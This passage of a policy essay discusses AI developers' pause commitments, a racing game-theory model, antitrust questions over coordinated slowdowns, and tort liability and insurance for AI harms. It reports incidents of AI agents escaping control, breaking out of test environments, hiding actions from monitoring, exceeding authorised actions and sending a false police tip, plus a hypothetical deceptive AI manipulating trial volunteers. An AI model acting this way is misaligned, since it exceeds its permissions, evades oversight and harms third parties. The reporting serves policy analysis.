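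The condition that Anthropic have a lead also seems unlikely to hold for long. Anthropic would need clear evidence that no competitor will soon build a similar model, and the AI Futures Project estimates the leading company's real advantage at zero to two months. Anthropic judges for itself whether it has a lead. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but this does not commit it to pausing.

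Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the danger depends on what all developers do. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

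Anthropic's announcement (2026) also described how difficult the old thresholds had been to apply. By May 2025 the company could no longer show that its models were unlikely to help someone make a biological weapon, so it added protections. It couldn't show that the risk was high either, even after supporting a large laboratory trial, partly because more powerful models came out before researchers could finish such studies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company that paused alone on evidence like this would probably seem to be raising a false alarm.

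Karnofsky also thinks the pledge had started to distort Anthropic's judgement. If the company declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would need safeguards that he believed it could put in place only by pausing, perhaps for years. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result. But a company that has promised to stop if it finds a danger has a reason not to find one, as does a company that fears blame.

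In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that it was better to abandon the pledge openly than to break it quietly later, but he objects that people had relied on it. Many people who feared a catastrophe had seen the pledge as a compromise in which they tolerated Anthropic's work because it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Karnofsky concedes that Anthropic was responsible for this impression.

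Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to drop it, but he would still hold the company accountable for having made the promise. That seems fair, because a company that faces no consequences for breaking a promise can make the next one just as lightly.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably, because they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't keep. They still think something has been lost, because a pause by Anthropic would have been a credible sign that it took the danger seriously, and a published report that admits a high risk while defending a model's release will not cause the same alarm. They also argue that if the problem is collective, Anthropic ought to campaign harder for regulation.

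Karnofsky doesn't believe that a voluntary policy would make any frontier developer pause for long. He accepts the conclusion a regulator might draw, that society can't leave the matter to the companies. If he is right, the old pledge gave the public false comfort, and the duty to stop a dangerous project has to rest at least partly with someone other than the developer.

### OpenAI's two pauses

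OpenAI stopped some of its work in 2026 because of accidents, not because a model had crossed a threshold. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the Hugging Face intrusion had forced the company to pause model training, according to *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI said that the pause in training that prepares models for release lasted two weeks. It delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

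The second pause followed the agent's escape on 20 September and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It reported that the agents had found no easy way to reach the internet while hiding their activity.

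OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and announced it on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the public had no chance to object beforehand. The company had decided when to stop, which repairs were sufficient and when to start again. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research published findings from a separate review of OpenAI's internal systems. They had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

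The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. Giving up a release presumably loses a company sales, so this is some evidence that OpenAI took the problem seriously. But a company can keep using a model internally after it cancels the release, and an unreleased model can still do damage, as one did at Hugging Face.

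The two pauses total about 25 days. That could be a large part of a lead of two months at most, although the August pause covered only some of OpenAI's training. Anthropic said on 31 August that it too had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, though its new policy did not require it to. Companies will therefore sometimes stop without a binding promise, at least briefly and after a scare. Neither company has faced the much harder decision of whether to stop for a year while a rival overtakes it.

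### Why companies race, and when they would stop

A model with two companies shows why stopping is difficult. Each company can slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets a payoff of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. The payoffs represent everything the companies care about, including money, influence and safety. The last column of the table subtracts 2 from both companies' payoffs whenever either of them races, to represent a shared risk.

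| Company | Rival | Company's result | Result with shared risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Slows down | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Slows down | 4 | 2 |
| Slows down | Races | 0 | −2 |
| Races | Races | 1 | −1 |

Without the shared risk, each company does better by racing, whatever the other does. If its rival slows down, a company gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing down. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* uses to explain why a company hesitates to pause alone. Promises to slow down don't help here, because each company would still do better by breaking its promise.

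The shared risk changes this. A company whose rival slows down now gets 3 by slowing down too and only 2 by racing, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. But if the rival races, the company still does slightly better by racing too, getting −1 instead of −2. Two companies that would both prefer to slow down can therefore end up racing because each expects the other to. They lack assurance, meaning a good reason to believe that the other will slow down.

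How much assurance a company needs depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is. Suppose it thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*. With a shared risk of 2, slowing down is worth 3*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 2, on average. Racing is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 1. Slowing down is better if *p* is above one half. For a shared risk of size *c*, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/*c*. A company that puts the risk at 10 should slow down even if it thinks its rival is just over 10% likely to do so, while a company that puts the risk below 1 should race whatever its rival does.

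Disagreement about the danger can therefore ruin an agreement even if most companies are worried. Karnofsky strongly denies that the current situation is a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity. In the model, these could be companies that put the shared risk below 1. A worried company that knows it has such a rival can expect it to race, and may then race too.

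This last step assumes that a second racer adds no danger. If each racer lowers both companies' payoffs by 2, a company whose rival races gets −2 by slowing down and −3 by joining in, so it should slow down even alone. Much of the case for Anthropic's new policy depends on whether a second racer adds danger. The old exception had a similar rationale. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a rival was already creating a similar risk, because the risk it added would then be small.

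The earlier example of five developers, each with a 10% chance of causing a takeover, suggests that the added risk may not be small. If one of them stops, the chance of at least one takeover falls from about 41% to 34%. Anthropic could reply that its safety research also protects people from the other four. But its withdrawal would do no good overall only if each of their risks rose from 10% to about 12.3%. A company that stays in the race to make it safer is therefore claiming that its presence lowers each rival's risk by nearly a fifth. This could be true, but the company has an obvious interest in believing it.

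### The employees' letter and Amodei's three steps

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies made the first large public attempt to provide the missing assurance by publishing a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Its main request, quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, was that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. The signatories wanted the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, but they weren't asking for an immediate slowdown.

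The open letter soon passed 1,290 signatures, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, calls it the most important open letter in years and notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

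The request makes good sense in the model. If companies and countries could check on one another, each could slow down without trusting the rest. But the letter left building the tools for these checks to governments, and it did not commit the signatories or their employers to slow down once the tools existed.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The news agency ANI summarised his proposal as three steps:

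- Independent evaluators would work inside AI companies.
- The companies would coordinate the pace of their progress.
- Governments would cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that frontier development needs to be paced and pledged that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly that day, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

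Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was the exception. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. He has a point, since a company can fix a fault in its own product without consulting anyone. But Meta's example doesn't help a company that is afraid to delay because its rivals won't. Zuckerberg's position also gives Meta's rivals a reason to doubt that it would join them in slowing down.

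Public agreement probably made each company a little more confident about the others, but it could not do much more, because none of the executives had to give anything up to agree. Embedded evaluators could provide better evidence. An evaluator with access to two competing companies could tell each whether the other was keeping a training run within a stated limit, without revealing how the model worked.

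Whether this works depends on the terms evaluators work under. METR and Redwood staff investigated the July intrusion within limits that OpenAI set. Evaluators meant to reassure a rival or warn the public need access to internal models before an accident. They also need to be able to report a broken promise without the company's permission, and the company shouldn't be able to dismiss them for it.

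Anthropic's policy already provides for some outside scrutiny. Independent reviewers of its risk reports may publish their concerns about the company's conduct, as long as they don't reveal confidential information. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is separate from the company's management, can request a review and approves the choice of reviewers. But Williams and Freund note that the policy requires a review only in narrow circumstances, and that otherwise Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The reviewers also read a report every few months rather than observing on site while a model trains.

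By late October there was little public evidence that either company had fulfilled the pledge. The closest thing was a review that METR and Redwood published on 22 October, which they called a pilot. It took place earlier in 2026, possibly before the pledge, so it may not count. The review suggests that outsiders can find weaknesses a company has missed. However, OpenAI had resumed training three weeks before the reviewers said they had not verified its repairs. If OpenAI had needed an evaluator's approval to restart, the evaluator could have insisted on checking the repairs first.

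### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States. According to Fortune, they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through the statements of 12 September, and that this reduced the value of the subscriptions. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to the companies agreeing to do so.

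If they are right, a company may legally pause alone, which puts it at a competitive disadvantage, but companies may not agree to pause together, which would reduce that disadvantage. In the model, with the shared risk included, slowing down together is worth 3 to each company, and racing while the other slows down is worth 2. If an agreement exposed each company to an expected legal cost of more than 1, a company would do better to race even if it was certain that its rival would slow down.

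The suit has some basis, because antitrust law is meant to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. Companies can use such agreements to save money or to protect themselves from newcomers. Citing safety may not be a sufficient defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members on the grounds that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The court held that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

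Nick Rowley, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, also considers AI dangerous, and says it could "kill us all" if private agreements between powerful, profit-seeking companies control its safety. His clients don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption from antitrust law. They believe elected officials should decide how fast AI develops. This view has considerable merit, because the heads of four companies have no mandate to decide for everyone else, and an agreement among the leading companies could also help them stay ahead.

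The plaintiffs may have trouble proving that an agreement existed. Amodei made a proposal, and three other executives said publicly that they liked it. Musk's three words don't specify a speed, a date or a model. Subscribers would also have to show that they lost something, and Anthropic and OpenAI had already separately paused some work before the essay appeared.

The court has not decided these questions or whether the four companies broke the law, but it has kept the companies together in one case. SpaceXAI had tried to separate itself by invoking arbitration, a private procedure that would keep the claims against it out of court. Koenig (2026) reported on 27 October that the plaintiffs had asked the judge to refuse, and *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused.

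Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, where he wrote that it would help if the US government mediated the companies' discussions "or at least" enabled them by issuing a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed the idea of a federal framework but did not think OpenAI had to wait for an exemption before starting work. They may both be right about different activities. A company can admit evaluators or publish its test results on its own, and neither seems likely to restrict competition. An agreement to train models more slowly is much closer to what the plaintiffs describe, and a company would be wise to get permission before making one.

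Government permission for an agreement among developers may be hard to get, because President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". The voluntary accord that several companies later signed at the White House covers internal controls and outside auditors. A legal limit on all developers would largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies obeying the same law have not made an agreement with one another. It would also bind a company like Meta that did not want to join. Amodei and the people suing his company both think the government has to be involved, but he wants it to permit an agreement, while they would rather it set the rules.

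### What employees owe

The people who build these systems also have some responsibility, because they contribute to the risk and some of them know about dangers that nobody outside the company has heard of. Most can't stop a project alone, and someone who refuses to work on it can usually be replaced. But many of them acting together could stop it, as with the passers-by in the earthquake example. The letter of 28 July made it easier to act together by showing employees at competing companies how many others shared their concern.

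The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the letter's list of signatories on the day it appeared and counted 867 named and 267 anonymous. Nearly a quarter withheld their names, perhaps because they feared for their jobs, although Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. For a junior engineer, signing may be close to the limit of what one person can do. Amodei and Pachocki help run the companies that train the models, so they have much more power to slow the work down, and signing does much less to meet their responsibility.

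Most of the signatories presumably still work on AI. The case for staying is strongest for those who work on safety or could raise the alarm. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has written publicly that he thinks AI has a more than 10% chance of killing all humans within the next decade. Such a warning is hard to dismiss as ignorance when it comes from a current employee. If he left, Anthropic would still have its models but might have one fewer person trying to control them.

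Many people find it strange that someone could believe this and still work for an AI company, but it is defensible if the person's work reduces the danger more than it adds to it. Employees are poorly placed to judge whether their own work does. Habryka says the senior Anthropic employees who assured him about the old pledge are now worth at least tens of millions of dollars. They may be sincere, but someone with that much money at stake can easily find reasons to stay.

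An employee could guard against this by deciding in advance what would justify leaving, and telling someone. According to Mowshowitz, Karnofsky has written down the circumstances in which he would favour a unilateral pause. A private list is useful to its author, but colleagues and the public can hold him to it only if they can read it.

Those who stay also have a duty to pass on what they see, so that warnings don't remain scattered as they did at OpenAI before the July intrusion. Employees will be more willing to report concerns if it is safe. Under its policy, Anthropic lets staff report violations anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation and rules out contracts that would stop them from raising safety concerns in public. In July, however, the company narrowed access to its complete risk reports, which all staff with regular clearance could previously read. It now has to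 show them to at least 200 employees. Anthropic's reasons are that some of the information is highly sensitive and that the company is growing. These are reasonable, but fewer people can now notice if the public version leaves out something important.

Some people have resigned from AI companies because they felt they couldn't stay. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his shares in the company vested. Giving up money makes such a warning more credible, because it would be an expensive way to get attention. Resigning also ends a person's own contribution to the risk, which may be reason enough for someone who thinks the work is wrong, even if the company hires a replacement the next day.

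Employees who leave can no longer see what happens inside the company. Coxon can describe the dangers he knew about in September but not those Anthropic discovers later, and he can't vote against a decision or refuse to carry it out. Staying seems much more justified for someone with real influence over safety than for someone whose work mainly makes the models more capable and whose warnings managers ignore.

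Employees could also make the kind of conditional promise that Anthropic gave up. Researchers at several companies could announce that they would stop work on a model if an independent evaluator found that it had escaped its developer's control and the developer carried on regardless. A company could easily replace one researcher who made this promise, but not several hundred with rare skills. Each would need to trust the others to keep the promise, and it is unclear how far the law would protect them from being fired.

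## Strict liability and punitive damages for AI developers

An AI developer that breaks a voluntary promise may lose some goodwill, but it could lose far more if courts made it pay for the harm its systems caused. Tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation, can prevent harm as well as repair it, because a company that must pay for damage has a reason to avoid it. Liability also lets the company choose its own precautions, which is an advantage if it understands its systems better than any regulator does.

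In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that liability should be the main way to govern frontier AI. He was replying to three other scholars, who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until governments wrote proper regulations. Which view is right depends partly on whether the threat of a lawsuit can prevent catastrophes as well as ordinary accidents.

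### Negligence, dangerous activities and defective products

Most accident victims have to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. Courts usually judge care narrowly. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of a driver who runs someone over with an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or needed such a large car. Likewise, a developer that ran all the standard tests would probably escape liability for releasing a dangerous model, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to work.

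Strict liability makes a developer pay for the harm its model causes, even if it took reasonable care. Suppose a developer would earn $50 million from releasing a model that would do $80 million of damage on average, even with all the standard precautions. Under negligence law, the developer would pay for none of this damage, so it would release the model. Under strict liability, it would expect to lose $30 million and would hold the model back. Now suppose a new safeguard that no other company uses costs $20 million and cuts the average damage to $10 million. Only strict liability gives the developer a reason to buy it, because it could then release the model and still make $20 million.

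Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, an English case the House of Lords decided in 1868. A mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir, and its water burst through disused mine shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay because he had brought something onto his land that was likely to do damage if it escaped. American courts apply a similar rule to abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting with dynamite. An activity generally qualifies if it is uncommon and carries a serious risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care.

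Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, argues that advanced AI belongs in the category of ultrahazardous activities. Developers themselves say that their models are getting better at hacking and that no safeguard is perfect. It is less clear whether the activity is uncommon. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, but only a few companies train frontier models, just as many people drive through tunnels but few blast them out of the rock.

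A bigger obstacle is that courts have usually limited the rule to injuries and property damage, whereas hacking by AI agents has so far led mostly to stolen data and financial loss. Porcaro acknowledges this but thinks courts could extend the rule, especially if a cyberattack also did physical damage. A takeover that killed people would count as physical harm, but nobody could sue over it. The obstacle matters because it could block lawsuits over smaller incidents, which courts can handle.

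Product liability seems a more natural fit for a chatbot. A manufacturer can be liable to anyone its defective product injures, including a bystander. If a bottle explodes because of a flaw in the glass, the manufacturer's care is no defence. But if the fault is in the design, many American courts ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have used a safer one, so much of the argument is again about reasonable care. With frontier AI, nobody may know of a safer design. The law is also unsettled on whether software is a product. And a company that keeps a model for internal use, as OpenAI did with the main model in the Hugging Face intrusion, has not sold it to anyone.

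Legislators could settle some of this. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and give victims a federal right to sue, according to *Durbin, Hawley, Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*. A New Jersey bill would make chatbot providers liable for any injury to a user even if they took all reasonable care, as Landes reports in *New Jersey Wants to Make AI Companies Pay $5,000 for Every Violation*. A state Assembly committee approved it on 19 October 2026. But this rule would protect only users, so a company hacked by someone else's agents would probably have to rely on older law.

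California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by claiming that the system caused the harm autonomously. This is sensible, since otherwise a developer could reduce its liability by giving its systems more independence. But the law doesn't create strict liability. A victim still has to prove negligence or a defect where the ordinary rules require it, and the developer can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that something else caused it.

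### Damages nobody could pay

US government agencies value a life at more than $10 million when they assess safety rules, so an AI system that killed a million people would do at least $10 trillion of damage. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 0.1% chance of causing this. The average loss to society is 0.001 × $10 trillion, or $10 billion. But the developer can lose only what it has, so its average loss is 0.001 × $100 billion, or $100 million. A $200 million safeguard that removed the danger completely would therefore cost the developer more than it saved the developer.

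Strict liability doesn't help with a judgment-proof developer like this one, because it makes a lawsuit easier to win but doesn't give the defendant more money to pay damages. Shareholders don't cover the rest, since the law limits their losses to what they invested. Weil points out that once a harm is large enough to bankrupt a company, the company has no financial reason to prevent it from getting larger. After a takeover, the developer would not have to pay even the $100 billion.

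Anthropic has more money than the company in this example, but not nearly enough to cover a $10 trillion loss. On 26 October it published its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* reports that Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, which together would cover 1.3% of the loss. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*, media reports put the company's possible value at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, but that value would presumably fall sharply if its product killed a million people.

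Companies usually insure against losses they can't afford, but AI developers may not be able to do so for some AI losses. In its prospectus, quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, Anthropic writes that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident. It adds that it may be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all. Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that the company's insurance didn't pay for all of its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's losses without limit.

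Prospectuses normally list many risks, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so the warning isn't a prediction. But insurers seem to be similarly worried. OpenAI had obtained only about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 American states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

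The prospectus might also help a future plaintiff. Anthropic tells investors that its models may take harmful actions nobody intended, so it could hardly argue in court that such behaviour was unforeseeable.

### Weil's charge for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation. In one of his examples, a drug company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial, and when the system can't find enough volunteers honestly, it manipulates people into taking part. Some suffer terrible side effects. Their injuries are small compared with what a deceptive system might do if it waited for a chance to escape human control,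 and Weil would make the company pay punitive damages for having taken that larger risk.

The added charge is

charge = (chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) ÷ chance of a smaller case.

Dividing by the chance of a smaller case makes up for the times when nothing happens and the developer pays nothing. If the developer above has a 5% chance of causing a smaller case that ends in court, the charge is (0.001 × $10 trillion) ÷ 0.05, or $200 billion. A 5% chance of paying $200 billion is an average loss of $10 billion, which equals the average loss to society.

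A company worth $100 billion could pay only half of this, so its average loss would be $5 billion. That is still 50 times its average loss from ordinary damages for the catastrophe. The table shows how the result changes if smaller cases are more or less common, with the chance of catastrophe held at 0.1% and its cost at $10 trillion.

| Chance of a smaller case | Charge in that case | Share a $100 billion company could pay | Company's average loss |
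|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100 billion | All | $10 billion |
| 5% | $200 billion | Half | $5 billion |
| 1% | $1 trillion | A tenth | $1 billion |
| None before the catastrophe | Never levied | Nothing | Nothing |

Weil expresses the same limit as a ratio. If 1,000 smaller cases occur for every catastrophe, punitive damages can account for a catastrophe up to 1,000 times as large as the biggest insurable loss, but if only ten occur, the limit falls to ten times that loss.

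If an AI takeover happens without a smaller incident first, no court will ever award punitive damages. This could happen with the most dangerous systems, which might hide their goals until it was too late. Weil accepts that if such warning incidents turn out to be unlikely, governments may need to approve models in advance, as they do with drugs. His remedy is therefore much more promising for dangers that show up early, such as careless hacking by agents, than for a deceptive AI system that waits to act.

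### Would the charge make AI safer?

A developer might prevent the smaller cases without making a catastrophe less likely. If it could always pay in full, it would gain nothing, because the charge rises as the smaller cases become rarer. But a developer that can't pay in full does gain. In the table, cutting the chance of a smaller case from 5% to 1% reduces its average loss from $5 billion to $1 billion.

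Weil recognises this problem and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest effective measures against the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. For example, a filter that stops a model from sending threatening emails might prevent some lawsuits without changing the model's goals, whereas a reliable test for deception would probably help with both. This is the right distinction, but judges would find it hard to apply because safety researchers disagree about which measures work against a takeover.

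Many near misses also have no victim who could sue. *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026) describes an Anthropic research agent that tried to fill in US visa applications and sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. The applications were incomplete and the police system marked the tip as spam, so neither had much effect. Anthropic told the governments involved only months later, apparently because it had just found the incidents in its records. A company facing a $200 billion charge would have even less reason to search its records. The proposal would need a duty to report incidents and a severe penalty for hiding them.

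The size of the charge depends heavily on a guess about the chance of catastrophe. If a jury put it at 1% instead of 0.1%, the charge would rise from $200 billion to $2 trillion. At 0.01%, it would be $20 billion. Experts disagree by far more than this. Courts also have to estimate what an injured child would have earned over a lifetime, but they can use wage statistics to do so. Weil wants researchers to develop better methods for estimating the risk. His defenders can also say that charging nothing amounts to guessing that the risk is zero, which is probably a worse guess. Still, two juries could reach very different figures for the same incident. A legislature could reduce this variation by setting charges in advance for different kinds of incident.

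American courts could not award such sums today. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says the two main gaps in current law are the need to prove negligence and the tight limits on punitive damages. Courts generally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the US Supreme Court held that few awards above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. If the victim received $10 million in compensation, that ratio would allow about $90 million in punitive damages, less than 0.05% of the $200 billion charge. A legislature might be able to create a separate charge paid to the state, but the companies would certainly challenge it.

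### Harms with no clear defendant

Liability also requires a victim to trace the harm to a particular defendant, and sometimes the causal chain is too long. Weil gives the example of Meta's release of its Llama 3.1 model. By helping other developers catch up, the release may have led the leading companies to rush out their own products. If one of those products injured someone, the victim couldn't sue Meta. It would also be hard to sue over gradual disempowerment, in which thousands of employers and officials each hand a few more decisions to AI. Weil agrees that such harms need other policies.

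Kahn warns that strict liability could limit open-source AI. A company that publishes a model's weights can't monitor what people do with the model or take it back, and it usually earns nothing from those who download it. If it had to pay for all the resulting harm, it might stop publishing, and researchers and small businesses would lose free models they rely on. That would be a real loss, but caution matters most when a release can't be reversed. A general exemption for open models would also let a developer avoid liability by giving its most dangerous model away. A better compromise would be to apply strict liability only to models above a certain level of dangerous capability, whether open or not.

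Kahn thinks strict liability might also push AI companies to compete with their own customers. A developer liable for what a bank does with its model might prefer to offer the banking service itself, to control the risk and keep the profit. Porcaro's version could make both the company hosting a model and the customer using it liable for the whole loss, so a victim could collect from either. This protects victims if one of the two is bankrupt, but a small business might have to pay for a flaw it had no way of finding. Contracts can shift the cost back to the developer, as Anthropic's indemnities may do, though a small customer may lack the bargaining power to get such terms.

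A developer with few assets in the victim's country may be able to ignore a judgment there. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. He also accepts that liability would do little to deter governments that build AI, since they are generally immune from lawsuits and officials care more about politics than about damages.

Even a well-calculated charge might not stop a company that expected to earn trillions by reaching AGI first. Weil argues that strict liability slows AI development only if the risks begin to rival the benefits. This argument is less convincing when companies are competing for a single enormous prize.

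### Compulsory insurance

Lawsuits come after a harm, but a government could require developers to buy insurance before they train or release a model. In its description of a February talk, Harvard College (2026) outlined Weil's framework, which combines strict liability and punitive damages with compulsory insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities. An insurer would have its own money at stake, so it would want to test the model. It could charge more for weak safeguards or refuse cover, and a developer that no insurer would cover could not train or release its model.

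The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI. It would apply strict liability only to some AI harms, and might ease the rules for technologies that prove safer than what they replace, such as future self-driving cars. This seems better than one rule for all AI, because making a safe product more expensive can leave people using a more dangerous one.

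But insurance has the same limit as the developer's own assets. An insurer whose policy covers up to $50 billion loses the same amount whether the damage is $50 billion or $10 trillion, and it would pay nothing after an AI takeover. Requiring coverage for the full $10 trillion would in effect ban the model, since no insurer could provide that much. Punitive damages for near misses would give insurers a reason to care about the larger risk, but California and New York generally don't allow companies to insure against them. Those rules would probably have to change for Weil's framework to work.

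One precedent is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance, makes all of them contribute after a large accident and caps their total liability. A similar shared fund for AI would give developers a reason to monitor one another's safety practices. Weil objects to a cap, which he thinks makes sense only if the purpose is to compensate victims. He wants developers to take the whole loss into account so that they have a reason to prevent a catastrophe. He adds that regulators know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody can yet write rules that would do the same for a frontier AI system.

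### What Congress has proposed

The July intrusion made liability a serious subject in Congress. At a hearing on 30 September, Senate subcommittee chairman Hawley argued that AI developers should face the same product-liability standards as other manufacturers (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). He took no position on whether AI threatens humanity's existence. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he objected to companies talking about "the end of the world, but don't blame us". Chris Painter, the president of METR, asked for more public information about AI capabilities, safeguards and incidents, which victims would need to win a case.

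Graham's (2026) *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* reports that by the next day Hawley and the Democratic senator Chris Murphy had introduced a bill. Their AI Agent Accountability Act deals with hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that someone who knowingly runs an agent would be liable if the agent recklessly caused damage, and that a developer would be liable if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to provide reasonable safeguards. A developer with reasonable safeguards could cause a great deal of damage and owe nothing under the bill, so it doesn't impose strict liability, despite Hawley's slogan that those who break something should pay for it.

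On 7 October, Representative Lori Trahan, a House Democrat, presented the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Grande (2026), in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*, describes it as draft legislation. Third parties matter because, unlike customers, they can't negotiate with the developer beforehand, and a catastrophe would mostly harm them.

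Senate negotiators had meanwhile discussed a "duty of care" that would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, Reuters reported in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). This resembles negligence, except that the government could ask for proof before anyone was hurt.

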